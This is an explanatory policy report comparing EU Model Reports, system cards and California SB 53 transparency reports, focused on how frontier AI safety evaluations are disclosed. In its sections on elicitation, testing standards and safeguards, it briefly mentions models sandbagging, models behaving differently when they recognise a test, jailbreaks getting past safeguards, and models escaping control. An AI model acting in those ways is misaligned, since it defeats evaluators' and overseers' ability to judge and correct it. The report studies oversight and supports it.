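# EU Model Reports, System Cards and California SB 53 Transparency Reports Compared

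## What are the three reports, and who has to write them?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and describe those tests in up to three documents. A system card, which some developers call a model card, describes a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Developers publish it with the model, and began doing so by choice. A Safety and Security Model Report ("Model Report") goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Developers that have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") submit one when they place a model with systemic risk on the market. Systemic risk is the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers to publish a transparency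 report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model.

### Safety evaluations

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could contribute to serious harm. Testers may ask the model virology exam questions, set it hacking exercises in an isolated network, or compare how far novices get with a laboratory task with and without its help. They may also try to get past the model's safeguards with prompts, a practice called adversarial testing or red-teaming.

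The score from such a test means little without the method. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 10% of a set of hacking exercises, with one attempt at each. If the model has a 10% chance of success on every attempt and the attempts are independent, ten attempts per exercise would solve about 65% of them (1 − 0.9^10). An attacker who can run the model overnight will make more than one attempt. Other choices affect the score as much. Testers can give the model a code interpreter or withhold it, and they can count a refusal as a failure or first remove the training that makes the model refuse. The human baseline also matters, because a score of 20% means something different if human professionals scored 15% than if they scored 90%.

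Elicitation means using prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation to bring out the most a model can do in a test. Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe, so a low score should reassure readers only if they can see how hard the testers tried. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that when signatories of the Code decide whether a risk is acceptable, their safety margins must account for under-elicitation.

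### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper circulated in October 2018 and presented in January 2019. The card was meant to be a page or two accompanying a trained model, stating its intended uses and how well it performed for different groups of people. One of their worked examples was a model that detected smiles in photographs. They were concerned about uneven accuracy across age, sex or skin type, and they expected the reader to be someone deciding whether to use the model.

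OpenAI's GPT-4 system card of March 2023 served a different purpose. It ran to some 60 pages and described how outside experts had probed the model for help with weapons, cyberattacks and other harms. The word "system" signalled a wider subject: the filters and usage rules around a model as well as the model itself. By 2026 the longest cards exceeded a hundred pages, though length, content and timing had remained each company's own decision. California's legislature gave that discretion as a reason to act. In the findings that open SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, it credited the major developers with having made published safety frameworks an industry practice, then added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". (A safety framework is a developer's standing document on how it assesses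 and limits severe risks.)

### The European route

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers (the companies that put models on the market) when a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission designates it as equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. According to DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in total, a rough test that a developer can apply before training ends.

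A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold.

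A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of reasonably foreseeing that it will, and must include its compute estimate and the method behind it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). It may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Splitting the work into stages does not help a provider stay under the threshold, because the Commission counts the model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run and treats the provider's later development as part of the same model (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

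Article 55 then imposes four duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level; track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article 55 does not mention a Model Report. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the Article's general duties into ten commitments, and the Model Report comes from Commitment 7.

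The Code is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it, the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) later confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, and only the third chapter, Safety and Security, concerns Article 55.

Many summaries wrongly credit signatories with a "presumption of conformity". In EU product law, that phrase means an authority treats a product that meets a harmonised European standard as compliant unless it can show otherwise. Article 55 attaches the presumption to harmonised standards. Until such a standard appears, providers may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, which is weaker than a presumption. In the first of the chapter's objectives, Samwald and colleagues wrote that adherence "does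 not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission could still find that a signatory who followed every measure had breached Article 55, although a provider with a complete and honest Model Report would start from a strong position.

Signing does make a provider's relationship with the regulator more predictable. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, according to its *General FAQ*. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means, such as a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory can withdraw at any time. It can also opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of signing for the obligations in that chapter.

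The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before the duties began comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems and did not change the core requirements, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

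The AI Office used its new powers within the month. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August and notes that providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be correct because his firm represents providers before the AI Office.

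### The California route

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It addresses catastrophic risk, which is narrower than systemic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the causes listed in the law: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

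The statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because this threshold is part of the definition, a developer whose model exceeds it cannot avoid the law by arguing that the model is harmless, and no Californian agency can designate a model below it. However, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027.

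Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. It is a large frontier developer if its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model, but only large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could therefore train a model with more than 10^26 operations and publish a transparency report that contains no evaluations. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Any frontier developer may put the information required in the transparency report in a system card instead of a separate report.

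### Which developers are covered

A company's duties under Article 55 are the same whether or not it signs the Code, and a company with no systemic-risk model may still sign the Safety and Security chapter. On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, several of them small firms far from the frontier. It listed xAI, Elon Musk's company, as a signatory to the Safety and Security chapter only. A month later, عرب 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a report from an Arabic-language news site, still included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

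Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it was not on the September list. DeepSeek and Alibaba were also absent. Reports from the summer of 2026 that Meta had accepted a European code refer to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, as the headline *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) shows.

It is harder to establish which legal duties apply to whom. SB 53 creates no public register of frontier developers, few companies disclose how much computation they use, and the Commission has not named the recipients of its August requests. OpenAI is the clearest case because in May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with both SB 53 and the Code (OpenAI, 2026). In the table, "very likely" marks an inference from the scale of a developer's leading models and, for SB 53,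 its revenue.

| Developer | Safety and Security chapter (September 2026) | Article 55 duties | SB 53 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed, with the whole Code | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| Anthropic | Signed, with the whole Code | Very likely | Very likely large |
| Google | Signed, with the whole Code | Very likely | Very likely large |
| xAI | Signed this chapter only | Very likely | Very likely large |
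| Meta | Not signed | Very likely | Large if any model exceeds 10^26; unconfirmed |
| Microsoft | Signed, with the whole Code | Unknown for its own models | Large if any model exceeds 10^26; unknown |
| Amazon | Signed, with the whole Code | Unknown for its own models | Large if any model exceeds 10^26; unknown |
| Mistral | Signed, with the whole Code | Unconfirmed | Unknown, on computation and on revenue |
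| DeepSeek | Not listed | Unknown; V3 fell below the threshold | Unknown; V3 fell below the threshold |

Microsoft and Amazon are uncertain cases because both sell access to models that other companies trained. Under SB 53, the developer is whoever trained the model or initiated its training, so hosting a frontier model does not make a company a frontier developer. The Californian definitions don't depend on where a developer is based, but it is unclear whether the state could enforce them against a company in China, such as DeepSeek. The European Commission has already included Chinese firms in its August requests, according to عرب 48.

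### Models under one regime only

The largest group consists of models trained with more than 10^25 but no more than 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that these models pose systemic risk, while California's SB 53 does not cover them. Llama 3.1 405B is an example, though the EU's grace period for older models gives its provider until August 2027 to comply. A model below 10^25 that the Commission designates as posing systemic risk would also fall under the EU regime alone.

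Some models fall only under California's law. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and keeps it off the European market must publish a transparency report but does not have to write a Model Report. The same would be true if a provider persuaded the Commission that such a large model posed no systemic risk, though a leading developer seems very unlikely to succeed in making that case.

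A model that a company uses only internally requires neither a Model Report nor a transparency report. Signatories owe the Model Report when they place a model on the market, and SB 53 requires the transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which the statute defines as making it available to third parties for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A large frontier developer must still send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, so California gets some information about such a model even if none is published.

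Developers who publish a model's parameters for free still have mostly the same reporting duties. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk, and SB 53 counts making a model available for copying and modification as deployment. If a model is below both thresholds and the Commission has not designated it as having systemic risk, neither law requires a report on safety evaluations, and the developer can choose whether to write a system card.

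## What must an EU Model Report say about evaluations?

Commitment 7 of the Code lists what signatories must put in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the report must say what the developer evaluated, how, and with what results. Those results must support the developer's argument, required by Measure 7.2, that the risk is low enough to release the model. The report must also describe the model and its intended behaviour (7.1), include reports from outside testers (7.4) and flag technical changes that could alter the risks from AI models more widely (7.5). One report can cover several models if the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail.

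### Results and methods

The main requirement, Measure 7.3(1)(e), is that the report include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. For each evaluation, the developer must describe how it ran the test, which tasks it included, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare the scores with human baselines "where applicable", across model versions, and across evaluation settings.

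A Model Report must give more than a score. If a model scored 10% on a set of hacking exercises, the developer would have to describe the exercises and state how many attempts the model had at each, which tools it could use, and whether a refusal counted as a failure. If the developer also ran the exercises with ten attempts, or on a version without safety training, the report should include those scores too. It should also include the scores of any human professionals who tried the same exercises, though the words "where applicable" leave it unclear whether a developer without a human baseline has to obtain one.

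The developer must also describe the access and resources it gave its own testers and outside testers. It can instead arrange for the outside testers to send these details directly to the AI Office when it submits the report. The details help readers interpret low scores. If outside testers had three days with a version that refused most of their requests, their failure to get dangerous help from it is weak evidence that the model can't provide any.

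To connect scores to actual harm, the developer must also report the results of its risk modelling, meaning its analysis of the pathways by which the model could contribute to a disaster, and estimate how probable and severe the harm would be. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, called this "a pretty big deal" because companies had almost never published the scenarios behind their risk thresholds. He hoped for estimates in ranges, such as a 1 to 10% chance that someone would misuse the model to kill more than a thousand people. Under the Code, a developer can give either such numbers or a qualitative score such as "moderate".

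The glossary at the end of the chapter defines "including", the word that introduces the items in Measure 7.3(1), as marking the start of a minimum set. A developer that covers every listed item may therefore still have to give the AI Office other information if it is relevant to understanding the results.

### What five transcripts can reveal

Measure 7.3(1)(f) requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. A sample might be a question and the model's answer, or the full record of the model's steps (a trajectory) when a task takes many steps. The developer must also include any trajectory that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if it was not randomly selected.

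Transcripts can reveal faults that don't show in a score. The model may have refused the task, its code interpreter may have crashed, or the grader may have marked a correct answer wrong. If the interpreter crashed in 10% of runs and the developer counted those as failures, a reported score of 45% would mean that the model succeeded in 50% of the runs where the interpreter worked.

Five samples will usually reveal only common faults. If 10% of an evaluation's transcripts are flawed, five samples have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 samples.

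| Share of transcripts that are flawed | Chance that five samples include a flawed one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 25% | 76% | 11 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

These figures assume a large set of transcripts and a reader who recognises every fault on sight. The second assumption is optimistic, because a transcript of a failed attempt won't show that a better prompt would have succeeded. Five transcripts without faults are also weak reassurance, since at 95% confidence up to 45% of the whole set could still contain one.

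The AI Office is more likely to catch a fault that affects many evaluations, such as a bug in software that the developer used for all of them. A report on ten evaluations contains at least 50 samples. If the bug affects 10% of the transcripts in each evaluation, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of those 50 samples contains it.

The AI Office can also ask for more samples, and the developer must then supply a "sufficiently large number", for which the Code gives no figure. Based on the arithmetic above, 29 samples would be a sensible request if only a fairly common fault could change the conclusion, and about 300 if a rare one could.

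A harder problem is that the developer draws the sample. Campos praised the five-sample rule as a light-touch check because companies don't have to hand over all their evaluation data. Someone in his audience asked how anyone would know that the sample was random. He had no technical answer, but said that companies break the law less often than people expect and that one that did so systematically would probably get caught. The AI Office could make cheating harder by choosing the transcripts itself, by number, whenever it asks for more, because a developer that had picked five flattering ones would have to explain why the next 29 looked worse.

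### The standard of testing

A developer could accurately describe a bad test, so Appendix 3 of the Code sets standards for the tests themselves. These standards apply to the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before release, but not to the quicker checks, many of them automated, that it runs during training.

Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting. A developer can show this by using a large enough sample, repeating runs under varied conditions, or checking that the test questions did not leak into the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test, so the developer might document how the test environment differs from the real world. An evaluation is reproducible if other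 researchers can get consistent results with the same inputs, code and conditions. The developer can show this by, for example, giving the AI Office the data and the code.

External validity is probably the hardest to establish. Campos warned that situational awareness, a model's ability to recognise facts about its own circumstances, could drastically undermine evaluations in the coming years. If a model can tell that it is being tested, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

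The appendix also requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which must reduce the risk that testers fail to bring out what the model can do and the risk that the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who would misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario, and the conditions of expected use, such as the tools the model will have in the developer's products. For example, if the scenario involves a criminal group that could afford to fine-tune the model or build software around it, the developer can't rely on a few chat prompts.

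However, developers write these scenarios themselves, so they have some control over how much effort their testers must make. A scenario about a lone amateur requires much less effort than one about a professional team. The general duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation limits this freedom, because matching the misuser's effort is only the minimum requirement.

Testers also need enough time and resources. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period, for most risks and methods, to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. This is not a fixed minimum, but a developer that allowed one week would need a good explanation. Testers must have enough computing power for long runs and re-runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. Where appropriate, they should also have access to the version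 of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests a relevant PhD, the design of a widely used evaluation, or three years' work in the field as evidence of a tester's expertise.

### Outside testers

The developer must have independent external evaluators test the model in addition to its own testing, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has already been through the full process or that predates the Code. To use this exception, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, find that it scores no higher on suitable benchmarks (apart from negligible differences and harmless gains), and know of no other reason to think it more dangerous. Campos gave the example of a company that releases a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company shows that the large model is safe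 and applies similar safeguards to the others, it does most of the work on the large one.

The other exception is for a developer that searched early and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report must include any available reports from the external evaluators and explain why the developer chose those evaluators. A developer that used none must show that one of the exceptions applied. The measure covers only reports that exist, and only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a developer could apparently hire evaluators on terms that keep their findings out of the Model Report. Campos expected the measure to give governments the evaluators' unfiltered opinions,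 which may be optimistic given these limits.

### The case for release

The developer uses the evaluation results in what Measure 7.2 calls a detailed justification for why the systemic risks are acceptable. The developer's own safety framework sets the standard for "acceptable". For each risk, the framework normally sets out tiers of danger, which the developer must define in terms of capabilities and be able to measure. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

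Suppose that under a developer's framework, the risk of cyberattacks is acceptable if a model solves fewer than half of a set of expert-level exercises, and the new model solves 42%. The developer must still apply a safety margin and give the details in the report. The margin has to allow for later gains in capability, under-elicitation and safeguards that users might get around. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments. If better prompting added ten points to the previous model's score after its release, the same gain would put the new model at 52%, and the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back until it could show that the risk was acceptable. But the Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so a developer that chose five points could argue that this was "appropriate for the systemic risk".

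Developers often rely on safeguards to argue that a model's risk is acceptable. A model that can help with a biological weapon may still be acceptable if filters reliably block that help. The report must therefore compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model, and describe every safety mitigation and its limitations. The more the decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer must test it, including against jailbreaks (prompts that get past it) and fine-tuning that removes it.

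The developer must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop holding. In the cyber example, these might include a new prompting method that raises the score above 50%, or a new product that gives the model more powerful tools. The AI Office may find this list the most useful part of the justification, because the office can check after release whether any of the conditions has occurred. If one has, the developer must update the report.

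Finally, the report must explain how the developer decided to go ahead, including whether governments or other outsiders had a say and whether the external evaluators' findings affected the decision. Measure 7.5 adds information that might change how others should assess risk, such as a model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before answering) becoming harder for humans to read. Developers monitor that reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, so this change weakens both a safeguard and a method of evaluation.

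### Intended behaviour and the system prompt

Measure 7.1 requires a model specification because evaluators need to know how the developer wants the model to behave. The specification sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, and which topics it should refuse. It must also contain the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user starts typing. A test that omits the system prompt used in real conversations may give a different result.

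In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, Chan (2026) found several gaps in this short requirement. Chan takes the specification's purpose to be helping the AI Office judge whether a developer's safeguards fit the risks, and concludes that a principle needs any detail that could significantly affect a systemic risk. For example, "Do not comply with requests for obtaining" biological weapons would be too vague, because it leaves unclear whether the model may give general factual information about them.

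The same reasoning limits the duty to rank principles. By Chan's count, OpenAI's published specification has more than 30 principles, so hundreds of pairs might conflict. Chan argues that a developer only has to cover conflicts that could significantly change the risk, such as one between honesty and withholding dangerous information.

The Code refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one, but a developer may use different prompts in its app, its website and the API that connects other companies' software to the model. Chan concludes that the developer must supply the prompts for all its own products that use the model. This reading goes beyond the literal text, but a single prompt would give the AI Office little idea of how the model behaves in other products. For instance, the chat prompt for xAI's Grok 4 contained an instruction on political questions that was missing from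 the API prompt, and that instruction could matter to an assessment of manipulation. Chan's reading would also give the AI Office prompts that some developers keep private. In March 2026, xAI published its prompts and Anthropic published those for its web and mobile apps, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none.

### "Relevant", "appropriate" and "state of the art"

How much a Model Report contains depends heavily on a few flexible terms. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept as best, so the state of the art has to exceed a baseline set by the companies' own consensus. The glossary doesn't define "relevant", although which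 results reach the AI Office depends on it.

A high score on a test of biological weapons knowledge is clearly relevant even if the developer thinks little of the test, because the measure covers whatever is relevant to understanding the risk, not only what the developer relied on. If a developer gets a high score, finds a bug that inflated it, fixes the bug and reruns the test, it could reasonably report only the second score. But if the "bug" was a debatable decision about scoring, the first score is relevant too, and the AI Office may never learn that it exists.

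Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep a detailed description of the evaluations they conduct under the chapter, including the results, and a record of the key decisions in their risk assessment. They must also be able to justify their choice of a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method. They have to provide all this to the AI Office only on request, so the Office has to know what to ask for.

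Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that a provider can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little, because the provider decides what is relevant and how to describe it. One of the article's examples comes from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. When OpenAI measured Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could do the task but was unwilling. This rule avoids underestimating the model but sometimes overestimates it. OpenAI would have to disclose the rule in a Model Report because it is part of how OpenAI scored the test, but Measure 7.3 would not require OpenAI to identify the rule as a choice between two kinds of error, or to defend it.

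Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which developers make such judgement calls. Developers would enter each decision and the principles behind it, and the Office could then see which companies were consistent outliers. Developers would still be free to decide as they like. The taxonomy would mainly help with comparison. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 technical report from GovAI, also says that biological evaluations are hard to compare between companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It recommends a standard format for reporting biological uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone with dangerous biological work. It also found that evaluations cover trusted access programmes, in which vetted customers may get a version with fewer restrictions, less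 consistently.

The drafters had reasons for giving developers discretion. In the chapter's recitals, Samwald and colleagues say that finding the most effective safety methods is an evolving challenge, and they accept alternatives that a developer can show to be at least as safe. They also want the level of detail in reports to be proportionate to the risk. To prevent evasion, they add that everyone should interpret the measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Campos, who was outside the drafting group, similarly argues that the AI Office can raise its expectations as the "state of the art" advances, without rewriting the Code. Campos also argues that a company gains less by satisfying only the letter of one measure, because each measure serves a broader commitment.

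These are good reasons not to fix the tests in advance, since a list of required benchmarks from July 2025 would already be out of date. They are weaker reasons for leaving the reporting format open, because developers could run different tests, and improve them over time, while still reporting attempts, tools, refusals and baselines in the same way. The rule on five samples shows that the drafters could be specific about reporting when they wanted to be.

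In a statement accompanying the Code, its chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They called for regular reviews, for example every two years, and wanted the AI Office to give continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology developed. The statement appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

### Guidance up to December 2026

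As of December 2026, the AI Office appears to have published no template for Model Reports and no guidance devoted to Commitment 7. In September 2026, the European Commission offered providers a form for the Code's Transparency chapter, but only the chapter's text for Safety and Security. A template for reporting serious incidents has existed since 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Its fields follow Commitment 9 of the Code.

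The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, is the closest model for what guidance on Commitment 7 might look like. It covers Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It interprets the measures through their wording, context and purpose, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. Chan's brief provides similar guidance on the model specification but has no official standing.

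An agreed interpretation could also emerge from the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs. It held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* lists the safety topics as post-release monitoring and "marginal-risk" clauses, and doesn't mention Model Reports. Both topics still affect what a report should contain. The AI Office explained that data on how people use a model can complement pre-release evaluations and feed into the risk assessment. A marginal-risk clause in a safety framework lets a developer consider going further because a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office wants developers to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and, according to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*,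 under strict requirements for evidence and procedure. A developer that relied on one would presumably have to include that evidence in its justification under Measure 7.2.

The lack of a format could also make the reports less useful abroad. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, Christoph (2026) argued in February that the EU should specify evaluations and documentation clearly enough for a regulator in one country to interpret an evaluator's results from another. For now, signatories have the Code's text and whatever the AI Office tells them directly. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative, and reports that it has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

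## What must a California transparency report say about evaluations?

California requires much less than the EU Code of Practice does. Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, added by SB 53, sets out what a transparency report must contain. Every frontier developer must publish seven basic items, none of which concerns evaluations. Large frontier developers must also include four summaries, and any information about evaluations will be in those.

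### The seven basic items

When it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, or before, a frontier developer must publish:

1. its website;
2. a way for people to contact it;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages the model supports;
5. the types of output it produces, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses;
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A developer could write all this in an afternoon. The intended uses give a reader some idea of which tests would suit the model, because one that operates other software for hours needs different tests from one that translates documents. Only large frontier developers have to include more in the report.

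The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to basing requirements on company size. They argued that small companies can also build models capable of catastrophic harm, and gave DeepSeek as an example. Their letter is reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 11 September.

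Large developers have some control over when they must publish a new report. Section 22757.12 doesn't set a test for when they have modified a model "substantially" enough to need one, but their safety frameworks must explain how they decide. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to publish any criteria.

### The four summaries

A large frontier developer's transparency report must also summarise:

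1. the assessments of catastrophic risk that it conducted under its framework;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
4. other steps it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for that model.

Because these are summaries, a developer doesn't have to list the tests it ran or describe how it prompted the model or scored the answers. The third item covers how far outsiders took part, but not what they found. A developer that involved no outsiders would satisfy it by saying so. The fourth item covers anything else the framework promises, such as safeguards against misuse or a review by senior staff before release.

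In its September analysis, the Assembly committee wrote that the report must include "the results of any risk assessments". This is broader than the statute, which requires only a summary of those results. The committee also acknowledged that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

### How the framework sets the content

The first summary covers only assessments that the developer conducted under its own framework. Section 22757.12(a) requires a large frontier developer to publish this framework, comply with it, and describe in it how it approaches ten topics. Five of these bear directly on evaluations:

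- how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them;
- how it applies mitigations in response;
- how it reviews the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses third parties;
- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use.

The other five topics are the use of national and international standards, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters), the response to safety incidents, and internal governance. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online plain-language summary, puts the verb "approaches" in quotation marks. The word matters because the law requires a developer to have an approach to each topic and describe it, but sets no minimum for how demanding the approach should be.

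Suppose Company A promises in its framework to run hacking exercises, a laboratory trial with novices and a month of outside testing for every new model. Company B promises in its framework that a panel of senior staff will judge each model's risks. Company A might need thirty pages to summarise its assessments and Company B a paragraph, but both would comply. Company A also takes on more legal risk because it must do everything it has promised, so a cautious lawyer would prefer Company B's framework.

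The report can omit tests that the developer's framework doesn't cover. If Company A measures how well its model persuades voters, but its framework doesn't cover persuasion, the company need not mention the result.

Another gap arises because a developer has 30 days to publish a material modification to its framework and the justification for it. A developer could apparently revise its framework on 1 June, release a model on 10 June with a report on assessments under the revised version, and publish that version on 1 July. For three weeks, nobody outside the company could check the report against the revised framework.

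### Using a system card instead

Under section 22757.12(c)(3), a developer that publishes the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", is deemed to comply. The clause applies separately to the basic items and the summaries, so a developer could publish the basic items on a web page and the summaries in a system card. The developer must still publish all the required content, so even a long system card would not comply if it omitted the extent of third-party involvement.

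A company that already publishes detailed cards may only need to add a few missing facts. Anthropic supported the bill partly for this reason, writing in its letter to the Assembly committee that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, noted that the law compels disclosure from developers that hadn't followed the best safety practices, and named xAI.

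Anthropic also argued that, without a law, competitive pressure might lead companies to disclose less. SB 53 only partly prevents this. A developer that now publishes 200 pages could publish a much shorter document and still comply, because the law encourages but does not require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

### The shortest report that might comply

The following text is an illustration, with an invented company and model. It tries to cover the four summaries in as few words as possible:

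> Company A used its frontier AI framework to assess Model X for catastrophic risk from weapons, autonomous cyberattack and other crime, and loss of control. It used automated tests and expert judgement. The model did not reach any of the framework's thresholds, and the company considers the risk low. One outside organisation took part in the weapons assessment. Before release, senior staff reviewed the results and the safeguards, as the framework requires.

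These 71 words leave out almost everything a reader would need to judge the evaluations. If the framework's threshold for cyberattacks is solving half of a set of hacking exercises, Company A could write the same words whether Model X solved 2% of them or 49%. The reader can't tell how many attempts the model had, whether refusals counted as failures, or whether the testers used the version with the fewest safeguards. The reader also can't tell whether the outside organisation had a month with the model or an afternoon, or whether it disagreed with the company's conclusion.

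It is uncertain whether California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, would accept such a text. One could reasonably argue that a text giving only a conclusion does not summarize "results". A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* thinks the law probably requires sufficiently detailed statements about catastrophic risk, though this will depend on implementation. However, the Assembly committee wrote that developers must explain "whether and how" they assess these risks, which suggests that even a very thin assessment could be lawful if the developer describes it honestly.

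### Confidential summaries of risk from internal use

Section 22757.12(d) separately requires large frontier developers to send OES summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another schedule that they choose and tell OES about in writing.

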